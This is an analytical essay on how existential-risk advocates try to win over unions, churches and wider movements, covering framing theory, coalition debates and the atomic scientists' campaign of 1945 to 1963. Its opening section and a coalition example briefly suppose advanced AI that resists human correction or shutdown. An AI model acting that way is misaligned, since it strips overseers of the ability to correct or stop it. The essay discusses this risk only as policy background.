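# Can Existential-Risk Advocates Persuade Political Movements to Take Technology Threats Seriously?

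## Who is trying to persuade whom, and what counts as success

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. The second half of the definition covers cases where people survive but lose nearly everything. *The Precipice* (2020), by Toby Ord, the field's best-known book, includes a tyranny that can never be overthrown and an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Most catastrophes, even enormous ones, fall outside the definition. For example, a war that killed a billion people would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild.

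The technologies people usually have in mind are nuclear weapons, pathogens engineered to spread or kill more easily, and advanced AI. *Existential Advocacy*, by the legal scholar John Bliss (2024), reports Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years: 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 from AI, and 1 in 6 from any cause. Ord conceded that such figures are highly speculative, and his fellow Oxford philosopher William MacAskill thinks the total is probably below 1 percent.

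The main worry about AI is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down a system that acts against their interests. Experts visibly disagree about this risk. Bliss cites a survey in which about half of AI experts saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026) reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. A researcher could hold both views, since a 5 percent chance this century is not "imminent", but a union official who hears both will reasonably conclude that the experts are undecided.

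### A small field that aimed at elites

Existential-risk advocates are people and groups whose main political aim is to reduce such risks. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb were among the first. Many of today's advocates come from effective altruism, a philanthropic community whose members use evidence and arithmetic to try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The Future of Life Institute works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. ControlAI, a British non-profit, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the risk of extinction. PauseAI organises protests calling for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The Center for AI Safety directs much of its effort at researchers, running the workshops, competitions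 and fellowships listed in *Field Building Projects*.

There are few existential-risk advocates. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) counts roughly 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people in AI safety governance worldwide, compared with more than 2,500 organisations in a single climate network. He also says the field in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does advocacy, and he would like the ratio to change.

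For most of the past decade, the advocates' money went to persuading elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and that this spending built a supply of people who found work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

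Bliss's article in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics* is the closest look at how such people think about persuasion. Over three years he interviewed 53 of them, mostly legal and political advocates, who worked full-time at 18 organisations. Over five months in 2021 and 2022, he also watched 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, which students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded in 2020.

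On efficacy, he found that the advocates follow a method, whereas other activists answer to a constituency. The advocates choose a cause by asking how much is at stake, how few others work on it and how far extra effort would help. Then they reason backwards from the goal to the steps that would bring it about, and compare each step with doing nothing. The Legal Priorities Project began with engineered pandemics, because lawsuits over unsafe laboratories looked feasible, and moved to AI when legal openings appeared there. A teachers' union could not change causes this way, because its members joined for their own reasons, such as better pay, and would object if it worked on pathogens instead.

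The same advocates were gloomy about their audience. One told Bliss that "99.5% of policymakers" do not realistically think humans could go extinct within a hundred years. Another described lawmakers who ask how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

Bliss concludes that the advocates' approach to framing is almost point by point the opposite of what scholars of social movements think a mass movement needs. A frame is how a message presents the problem, who is to blame and what should be done. Among themselves, the advocates valued doubt and distrusted certainty. They hid their doubt from officials because, as one put it, "you need to speak a different dialect with them". Most disliked appeals to fear or anger, which they thought would pull the movement towards smaller and nearer disasters. They resisted a group identity, and Bliss notes that they did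 not even have a name for themselves. Many worried that "going broad" would politicise the issue.

One episode in the study, however, shows that outsiders can change their minds. A Kenyan member of the Legal Priorities Project led an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students in Nairobi. Some at first found concern for the far future "almost ridiculous", given the poverty, hunger and corruption around them. By the end, the fellows rated people of the far future as the cause most deserving of concern, according to the organiser's own survey. But these students had signed up for a course, and hardly any movement will listen to a visitor for eleven weeks.

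### Why many of them turned to the public

Two statements in 2023 made the argument public. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three most-cited AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. In both texts, experts were still addressing people in power, but outsiders could now cite them, so a bishop or a shop steward no longer had to judge the science alone. PauseAI's first protests began that spring.

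Experience with the elite route gave a further reason. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written in late 2025, credits the "inside game" with an executive order from President Biden that included transparency rules, a well-staffed AI Security Institute in Britain, and safety testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Meanwhile, AI investors and executives put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Safety advocates later formed their own super PACs, which had become a major funding force by October 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

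Advocates who appeal to the public and policymakers disagree about what those audiences lack. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most lay people and policymakers have never heard of the risk, so other groups are wrong to treat persuasion as the hard part. Viewing figures lend him some support. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". On his account, the issue lacks salience, meaning that people rank it too low among the issues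 they care about. A good video could help a great deal if Alfour is right, but it probably would not make people rank AI above rent and health care, which is the change Wiblin's diagnosis calls for.

Others think the turn is a mistake. The policy writer Anton Leicht wrote in 2025 that a popular movement would muddy the policy debate with misguided proposals, and Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, expects an alliance with wider anti-AI groups to be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstand the problem. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, says some of her colleagues regard the public as a "wild and crazy god" that could be awakened. She thinks the danger is small, and in *Memo* (2026) she proposed a membership group, Firebell, whose members would endorse one statement about the emergency and then spread it. Funding has lagged behind opinion. Groups that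 organise ordinary citizens remain very underfunded compared with the rest of the field, according to Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*.

### What a movement has that experts lack

Here, a movement is an organised group with its own goals and members, such as a union, a church network or a populist current, that did not already treat the threat as a priority. An audience without that organisation does not count. Experts can tell legislators what might happen, but a movement also has members who turn up, and many of them vote. Wiblin argues that politicians fear public opinion, and above all being blamed for a disaster that followed a clear warning. The research on law and social change that Bliss reviews also suggests that public pressure matters. Campaigners for same-sex marriage in the United States worked on local opinion and state legislatures before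 the landmark court case, and the visible demand probably helped judges to rule boldly and the public to accept the ruling.

Trust may matter as much as numbers. Bliss's interviewees met diplomats from poorer countries who resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because they distrusted the rich countries where the idea arose. In the United States, the advocates' links to AI companies and technology billionaires cause similar distrust. But a movement can accept that the danger is real without trusting the advocates. In September 2026, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future took this position in a statement that a former AI company employee could hardly have made, called *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*.

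Movements can also last for decades. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, points to the abolitionists, who formed their committee in 1787, won the Act against the slave trade in 1807, and needed about three more decades to end slavery itself. Transformer notes that people who expect dangerous AI within a few years do not have fifty years to wait.

### Four degrees of adoption

Adoption means that a movement takes up the threat. It has four degrees, each of which usually requires more from the movement than the one before.

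1. The movement signs a statement. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers, for instance, put their names to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).
2. It ranks the issue among its priorities. Pope Leo used his first encyclical, in May 2026, to warn of AI's risks to humanity, which shows where the subject stands with the head of the Catholic Church, if not with its parishes.
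3. It spends money or members' time. The campaign group Ekō built a petition site for the declaration, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), and set out to make it the largest public campaign on AI in history.
4. It helps to win a law or treaty. Hundreds of organisations joined the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which helped to bring about the United Nations treaty of 2017 that bans them.

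Segerie has a similar scale for individual policymakers. A policymaker at Level 0 is aware that serious people see a big problem. One at Level 1 is convinced, one at Level 2 is engaged and actively pushes for safety, and one at Level 3 is a champion who pushes even if that means acting alone or making some sacrifice. He reports that by mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as people in all areas. He places those discussions at Level 0 or 1, and counts roughly three champions. He thinks at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached Level 0.

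The ladder begins with a person's beliefs, whereas adoption begins with a public act, and either can happen without the other. A union might help pass a law that keeps humans in charge of AI systems because the law protects jobs, even if none of its officials believes AI could cause extinction. Segerie allows for this. Besides the "belief funnel" for policymakers, he describes one for the public, which makes inaction politically risky for politicians whatever they believe. A movement's support works mainly through this public funnel. He also warns that a recommendation adopted without its reasons is brittle, because nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. That seems right for a minister who took the advice as a favour. It is less clear for a union, which has its own reasons to support the law and will keep them as long as the law protects its members.

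### Why a signature proves little

Signing takes little effort, since Ekō asks only for an email address, a name and a country. Totals can therefore grow very large and make good headlines, as Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) shows, but they are little evidence of what any signatory would give up. An organisation's signature is stronger evidence because its leaders put some reputation at stake, though it may show only that they saw no harm in being listed with the other signatories. Lists of signatories also include the groups doing the persuading. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all appear on the declaration beside the unions.

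A broad text lets each group sign for its own reasons. The new allies "don't necessarily share" the advocates' most extreme fears, as The Philadelphia Inquirer put it, so a reader of the declaration might overestimate what its signatories believe. Readers can also underestimate it. Segerie describes about ten civil-society organisations, most of them earlier signatories of a call for "red lines" on AI, that wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The organisations privately took catastrophic risk seriously, but anyone reading their final text would have missed this. It named no specific risk, because they feared that officials would dismiss the letter at the first one they disagreed with. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and declined to sign. Showing that a group was persuaded therefore requires evidence of what it believed before and after, beyond the signature itself.

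### The evidence and its weak points

Much of what we know about approaches to movements comes from the people who made them. Bliss acknowledges he went from observer to active participant in the advocates' strategy discussions, and that his rapport with them likely influenced some of his interpretations. Segerie says he has "skin in this game" and tells readers to discount his claims accordingly. Most of the summaries Gates collected came from the organisations themselves, and nobody independently verified them.

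Simple counts can also mislead, because they depend heavily on which words someone chooses to look for. Segerie's team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found the word "takeover" in one. When they checked more broadly for any concern about loss of control, they found it in about 7 percent, though less than 1 percent explicitly mentioned extinction or disempowerment.

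| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of social movements | Why a threat might or might not take hold | Most of it concerns people with a grievance of their own, which future generations cannot voice |
| Historical cases | What movements did over decades, up to laws and treaties | Few cases, with many causes at work in each |
| Surveys | What people believe and how they rank it | A worried answer to a direct question costs nothing |
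| Message tests | Which wording shifts opinion | They measure individuals, often soon afterwards, and not organisations |
| Interviews and advocates' reports | How an approach actually went | The tellers have a stake, and failures may go unreported |
| Votes and laws | What changed in the end | Rarely clear who or what caused the change |

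## What theory predicts when outsiders bring a threat to a movement

Sociologists who study social movements have mostly asked how a movement recruits individuals. Their best-known answer is frame alignment, fitting an organisation's account of a problem to what its audience already believes and cares about. Snow, Rochford and colleagues developed the idea in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), using fieldwork on two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. They described four kinds of frame alignment: bridging, amplification, extension and transformation. The examples that follow are invented.

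Bridging connects groups that already think alike about a problem but have had no contact. Suppose a parents' association wants companies to test chatbots before children use them, and existential-risk advocates want companies to test all advanced AI before releasing it. Both think companies release AI too early, so the advocates need to do little more than introduce themselves and propose a joint demand.

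Amplification means making a belief the audience already holds more vivid or urgent. For example, advocates worried about nuclear war might approach a church that teaches its members to care for creation, and argue that a war that could destroy creation would be the worst breach of that duty.

Extension means that advocates widen their own programme to include something the audience wants. A group that fears engineered pandemics could campaign for better masks and paid sick leave to win over a nurses' union. It would then have to spend substantial time on sick leave, and some of its long-standing supporters would object. Movements that try extension often end up quarrelling over ideological purity and who should handle which issues.

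Transformation requires the audience to give up an old understanding. Nationalists may see AI as a race their country has to win. The advocates would have to convince them that the winner could lose control of the AI it built, so winning would protect nobody.

Bridging takes the least effort of these, but it only works where agreement already exists, and few movements have a settled view on human extinction. So advocates who want more than a polite hearing will usually have to choose between extension, which changes their own programme, and transformation, which changes the movement's beliefs. Dilution is mainly a risk of extension, while the risk with transformation is that the movement's beliefs don't change.

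*What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016), a study of protesters, found that frames resonated more when they appealed to people's everyday lives than when they were abstract, technical or distant. Warnings about losing control of AI are abstract, technical and distant, so they may resonate less. Frames also did better when they blamed a specific person or organisation. That is more encouraging for advocates, because a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, but advocates often blame competition between companies or countries instead of anyone specific. The study covered only people who had already turned out to protest, so its results may not hold for those who stay at home.

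### Why leading organisations take up some causes and refuse others

Persuading a union or a church also means persuading the officials who decide what it works on. Rebel groups face a similar problem when they seek support from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) abroad. In *Power, Exchange, and Marketing*, the political scientist Clifford Bob (2005) treats that relationship as an exchange. Most NGO staff care deeply about their causes, but their organisations also have to survive and grow, and many worthy movements compete for their limited attention. On this view, an advocate who brings a union a frightening argument also needs to offer something that helps the union survive or grow.

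In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter asks why leading organisations adopt some issues and neglect others that are just as pressing. According to E-International Relations' review of the book, she argues that "gatekeepers" such as Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the World Health Organization play the decisive role. They are more likely to adopt an issue if it has obviously vulnerable victims, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a credible solution and some emotional appeal, and if it differs from their existing work without clashing with it.

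The campaign against infant male circumcision shows how an issue can fail to win support. Amnesty found it hard to adopt without medical proof of harm. The people to blame would have been parents. The World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS programme were promoting circumcision to reduce the spread of AIDS, so any group that joined the campaign would have been working against them. The issue also competed with female genital mutilation, which most people considered much more serious.

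Extinction from AI has some of the same handicaps. Nobody can measure a harm that has not happened, the potential victims include the executives who would be to blame, and experts disagree about the remedy. But the campaign against "killer robots" grew without any victims, according to Carpenter in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, even though the weapons did not yet exist and the public had barely heard of them. A small group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had been raising concern about fully autonomous weapons since 2004, and established organisations virtually ignored it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and by mid-May 2013 there were 29 members.

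The case against these weapons had been available for eight years, so the argument alone probably doesn't explain the sudden change. Drones had become a familiar controversy in the meantime, which may have helped. But how quickly others followed Human Rights Watch suggests that they were watching each other. Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, found something similar in focus groups with practitioners. They named five influences on which issues get adopted: the campaigner, the adopting organisation, the political context, the issue itself and relations within the network. Practitioners "pay lip-service" to the full list, as Carpenter puts it, but when they assessed particular issues, they talked much more consistently about the issue and the network.

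A credible messenger may therefore matter less than existential-risk advocates tend to assume, and the first respected ally more. That would be good news for them, because their credibility suffers from the fact that people worried about AI risk helped found leading AI companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has pointed out how odd it would look if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

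This theory probably applies less well to unions and churches. Professional staff run most of the organisations Carpenter studied and can add campaigns fairly freely, whereas a union's leaders answer to its members.

### Shared demands without shared reasons

The main theoretical argument for a broad coalition is that a movement can help without believing in the threat. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people in legal disputes settle cases without resolving their deep disagreements over fundamental principles. They agree on the result and on fairly narrow reasons for it. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

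Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea to AI policy. They wanted scholars who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with scholars who work on the dangers of much more advanced AI. They recommended such an agreement when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, two scholars might both want researchers to be more careful about what they publish, one because criminals could misuse the work and the other because they fear the eventual open release of far more powerful systems. People from both camps had already worked together for years on the military uses of AI.

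Stix and Maas assume that a united front has far more influence on policy than separate subgroups do. One of their historical examples is the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists stayed in close agreement on concrete goals and persuaded key officials, which helped lead to the treaty of 1972. This is decent evidence that experts do better when they agree with each other, but we can learn little from it about alliances between experts and a union or a church.

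They also acknowledge drawbacks. Because the partners never examine their disagreement, nobody knows where it will resurface, and a change in the technology could suddenly split them. Agreeing early on one policy can also end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. And partners who agree carelessly may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and makes the remaining disagreement harder to discuss.

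Some AI safety writers call a coalition of this last kind a conflationary alliance, because an ambiguous word holds it together. For example, a union, a church and a group of existential-risk advocates might all demand "human control" of AI. The union would mean that a manager must approve every dismissal, the church that machines should not replace human care, and the advocates that people must be able to shut down a system that resists. A legislature could then pass a law about dismissals and announce that it had met the demand.

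Vague wording can still be useful. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" is crucial to making a constitution. Courts can usually then spend decades working out what such a phrase requires. A campaign has no court to interpret its slogan, and in practice whoever drafts the bill decides what it meant. Stix and Maas propose tying the agreement to a specific policy, for instance a certification scheme that names the safety tests a product must pass.

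The approach also seems better suited to demands that require little sacrifice. A testing requirement would affect most voters very little, so people can support it for many different reasons. Halting the development of superintelligence could mean giving up economic gains and negotiating with rival countries. Someone who joined the coalition over copyright might well leave once those consequences became clear. Sharing the advocates' reasons therefore probably matters more when a demand requires larger sacrifices.

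### The case against building a movement

Leicht makes the fullest opposing argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He doubts that complicated arguments about loss of control could ever draw a large protest, so organisers would have to recruit people through their fears about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies. Those people would become attached to particular demands and feel betrayed if the movement changed course.

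That is a serious problem in a field where the useful demands keep changing. Leicht gives the example of a movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. That demand would be unworkable today. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they can track their progress by counting deaths. Because nobody can measure a fall in extinction risk this way, Leicht expects the movement to drift or be taken over by people with more popular grievances. He compares it with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one policy but could not redirect them to anything else.

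The comparison may help his opponents more than he acknowledges. He wrote that AI safety had no single goal as ambitious as leaving the EU, but ControlAI's demand that governments prohibit superintelligence is at least that ambitious. The demand would still apply after many changes in the technology, although superintelligence would have to be defined in law.

He also fears that a movement would make AI policy more chaotic and partisan, especially in a populist election in 2028. If one party takes up all of the movement's causes, the other has a reason to oppose them all, including safety rules it might otherwise have accepted.

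Leicht argues that politicians care little about 5,000 protesters as voters but treat them as a sign of a much wider mood. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks popular opposition worked in that case because officials believed it was genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year organising it, supporters of the moratorium could have called it astroturf, a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one. Officials might then have discounted the genuine opposition as well.

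He does not oppose all alliances. He would like to see many separate organisations, each speaking for a narrow group on its own issue, such as artists on copyright or workers on jobs. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. He and the coalition-builders agree that other people's concerns can help, but disagree about whether those people should be gathered into a single AI safety movement.

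### The reply that a movement is coming anyway

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, argues for a broad coalition and quotes Leicht's objections. In the article, Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, says that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. If the safety community stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out". The article adds that a populist backlash already has leaders, including Senator Bernie Sanders, young influencers and opponents of local data centres.

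Advocates who join an existing movement can answer the charge of astroturfing fairly well, since they did not manufacture the movement. They have a weaker answer to the worry about drift, because a few hundred specialists among millions of people may have no say in where the movement goes and may share the blame if it goes in a foolish direction.

Another reply is that near-term worries lead naturally to the larger one. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of the unaccountable power of investors and executives. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, says advocates must take "side roads" because the direct route has left them stuck. Transformer describes loss of control as a natural extension of concentrated power.

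The two dangers are only loosely connected. A law that broke up the largest AI companies would address the problem McCoy identifies, but it might do nothing about loss of control, since a small company or a public laboratory could also build a system that nobody can shut down. For the indirect approach to work, people who join over jobs must later come to care about control, or the laws they want must happen to reduce both dangers. Leicht concedes that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and told Transformer, "I don't have a solution to it."

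### When radicals help moderates and when they hurt them

The radical flank effect is the influence that a cause's more extreme groups have on the success of its moderates. Radicals can help moderates, because an organisation with a ten-page proposal looks reasonable next to protesters who block roads, and officials may prefer to deal with it. They can also hurt moderates if the public or its representatives blame the whole cause for what the radicals do. Writing about environmental protest, Leicht says that much of the research suggests moderates can benefit as long as people see them as clearly distinct from the radicals.

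He thinks AI safety would fail that condition. Few outsiders can tell its organisations apart, and a movement started by safety donors would share its funders with the expert groups. An opponent could then discredit a think tank by pointing to any outburst at a protest, even if the think tank had nothing to do with it.

Two episodes described by Transformer show how this might happen. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. Then in April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's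 public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but a journalist could still link the group to the attack.

The article draws the opposite lesson from the attack, arguing that angry people need organised politics as an outlet. It adds that the climate movement grew for decades without the violence one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably made people violent. Leicht could reply that an outlet attracts angry people as well as calming them. Neither side offers evidence that would settle the question.

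These two benefits are in tension, because a coalition draws strength from joint statements, shared money and friendly contact, while moderates gain from radicals only if they keep their distance. The roles can also reverse. A legislator may see advocates who want to prohibit superintelligence as the radicals, and a union that asks for notice before layoffs as moderate by comparison. The union would then gain from the advocates' presence, and the advocates might get nothing in return.

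### The arithmetic of a diluted demand

A campaign's expected value depends heavily on the numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full demand would be worth 1 if it became law. The campaign's expected value is then the share of that benefit it keeps multiplied by its chance of success.

| Invented campaign | Share of the benefit | Chance of becoming law | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
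| Full demand, narrow campaign | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Diluted demand, broad coalition | 1/3 | 20% | about 0.067 |
| Diluted demand, broad coalition, after polarisation | 1/3 | 12% | 0.04 |

The broad coalition does a third better in the second row and a fifth worse in the last. If it keeps a third of the benefit, it needs a 15 percent chance of success to break even. At a 20 percent chance, it can give up at most three quarters of the benefit and still break even.

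The example can also include the damage to expert groups that Leicht fears. Suppose the expert groups' quiet work adds another 0.02, and the broad campaign destroys all of it. The narrow strategy then totals 0.07 and the broad one stays at 0.067, so the narrow strategy now ranks higher even without polarisation. If the experts lost only half of their influence, the broad strategy would still be ahead, at about 0.077.

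The table leaves out what happens after the vote. A weak law might create an agency whose officials later push for more, or it might persuade legislators that they have dealt with the problem. Either effect could easily outweigh the difference between 0.067 and 0.05.

Some of these quantities are easier to estimate than others. Surveys can track the gap between the parties, which bears on the fall from 20 to 12 percent, and message tests can show whether a near-term frame gains more support than an extinction frame. Legislatures have voted on enough modest demands to give a rough success rate. In historical cases, researchers can compare what campaigners first asked for with the final law or treaty to see what share of the text survived. The share of the benefit that survived is harder to know, because it depends on which parts of the text would have prevented the disaster. The 5 percent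 for the full demand is the least certain figure, because governments have very rarely given up a powerful technology before it existed.

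## The atomic scientists and the campaign against bomb tests, 1945 to 1963

The atomic bomb already existed when the first existential-risk advocates sought allies. In the autumn of 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, formed a national federation. According to *Atomic Power*, a newspaper report from that November, more than 90 percent of 1,300 scientific workers on the bomb joined. Most of the activists were young. Senior scientists such as J. Robert Oppenheimer already advised the government and mostly stayed out, according to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history thesis on the movement. The younger scientists had no such access, so they appealed to Congress and the public.

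According to Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the standard history, the atomic scientists mainly argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, that there was no effective defence against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. They proposed international control of atomic energy as the remedy.

### Unions, churches and women's groups take up the bomb

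In November 1945 the federation and eleven civilian organisations set up the National Committee on Atomic Information, which supplied speakers, pamphlets and articles in non-technical language. The partners included the country's two big union federations, the American Federation of Labor and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (Kerwin, 2012, *National Committee on Atomic Information Records*). The Federal Council of the Churches of Christ in America, the League of Women Voters and the National Council of Jewish Women also took part. These organisations already had members, newsletters and meeting rooms, so the scientists could reach a large audience without building one.

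By June 1946 the committee had sold 30,000 copies of a leaflet called *Education for Survival*. In the leaflet, the committee suggested that groups devote a meeting to the subject, press radio stations to cover it and write to Congress, but as a tax-exempt educational body it did not tell them which bill to support.

The scientists' main text was *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback from March 1946 that sold nearly 100,000 copies. Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and Oppenheimer contributed. Philip Morrison, one of the first Americans to see Hiroshima in ruins, devoted most of his chapter to an imaginary atomic bombing of New York because he thought Japanese streets would seem remote to American readers. Eugene Wigner explained atomic reactions by comparing them with burning coal. In the last chapter the federation urged readers to talk to their friends, stay informed and press their representatives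 to act, but the book ended without a plan. Drueding thinks the scientists believed, perhaps naively, that any reasonable person who knew the facts would reach their conclusions.

Several partners did much more than lend their names. The League of Women Voters put civilian and international control of atomic energy at the top of its two-year agenda. Three hundred delegates at a summer conference of young Congregationalists re-enacted the Senate's hearings on the subject.

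### A law won and a treaty lost

The scientists' first political fight was over the War Department's May-Johnson bill, which reached Congress in October 1945. It would have created a part-time commission with sweeping powers over atomic research and set prison terms of up to thirty years for passing on secrets. Military officers could have held the top posts, and many scientists assumed they would, although the bill did not require military control. A House committee closed its hearings after one day, then reopened them when the scientists protested. Congress received a large number of letters against the bill, which had failed by December.

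Senator Brian McMahon then introduced a bill for a full-time civilian commission. Two of the scientists' existing partners, the Congress of Industrial Organizations and the League of Women Voters, backed civilian control. So did the Farm Bureau and the General Federation of Women's Clubs, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The General Federation's witness told the Senate committee that military control would break with the American tradition of civilian government, an argument people could accept without considering whether atomic weapons threatened civilisation.

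In February 1946 Canada arrested 22 people on charges of passing information, some of it about the bomb, to the Soviet Union. Letters in favour of McMahon's bill almost stopped, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with access to all the commission's business. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, won General Eisenhower's support for limiting the military's role and helped Vandenberg write a milder version. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. It kept civilian control, but it also allowed the death penalty for deliberate leaks and gave the FBI wide powers. The clubs and unions wrote to Congress while the scientists were lobbying it, so it is hard to say how much they added, though the farmers' support for the physicists' position probably helped.

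The scientists could not win international control with the same methods, because a letter from the League of Women Voters had some influence on the Senate but none on the Soviet government. A government advisory board, whose most influential member was Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority to run everything from uranium mines to power plants. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its enforcement. The Soviet delegate refused, and proposed that countries pledge to destroy their bombs within three months. The UN committee declared a deadlock in 1948, and the National Committee on Atomic Information dissolved the same year.

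### Whether fear backfired

The historian Paul Boyer argues in *Fallout* (1998) that the scientists' reliance on fear fed the arms race they were trying to prevent.

The atomic scientists used fear deliberately. The chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you", and the office manager of the Chicago group advised one speaker to "scare them a little". According to Boyer, Americans came to fear the bomb but did not accept the scientists' remedy. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly backed him, because most people had decided they would be safer if their country had more and bigger weapons than any other. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped to lead the campaign, wrote in 1951 that scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

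The events in Smith's history, on which Drueding relies heavily, fit only part of this argument. The American and Soviet positions at the United Nations had hardened by late June 1946, less than two weeks after Baruch presented his plan. Baruch's changes and Soviet hostility can explain the deadlock even if Americans' fear played no part. Suspicion of communists also hurt the movement from within. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee on Atomic Information dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher, to remove any possible communist influence, Drueding concludes from FBI documents. Boyer acknowledges the outside causes. He could add that Drueding finds Smith too uncritical of the people she writes about, so her history may understate the harm they did to themselves.

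The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, would probably have made the hydrogen bomb popular even if the scientists had never frightened anyone. Boyer is more convincing on what happens to fear when the remedy disappears. In 1946 the scientists offered frightened people one remedy, international control of atomic energy. After the talks on it failed, people were still frightened, and the government offered them more bombs as protection.

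The effect of a frightening message also depends on events that campaigners do not control. In July 1946 the United States tested a bomb on 73 ships at Bikini, in the Pacific. Only two sank immediately, and press reports suggested that the scientists had exaggerated.

### Fallout and children's teeth

After American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific in 1954, the public gradually learned that nuclear tests were doing harm even in peacetime. The explosions threw radioactive material into the atmosphere, where it drifted around the world before coming down in rain and snow. This material included strontium-90, which can cause cancer.

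The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet by scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, explains how strontium-90 reaches a child. Strontium-90 is chemically similar to calcium, so plants take up both from the soil. Cows eat the plants, and both substances pass into their milk, which supplies about half the strontium-90 in the human diet. The child's body builds both into bones and teeth. Baby teeth were convenient evidence because they preserve some of the strontium-90 a child absorbed while the teeth were forming, and children lose them anyway.

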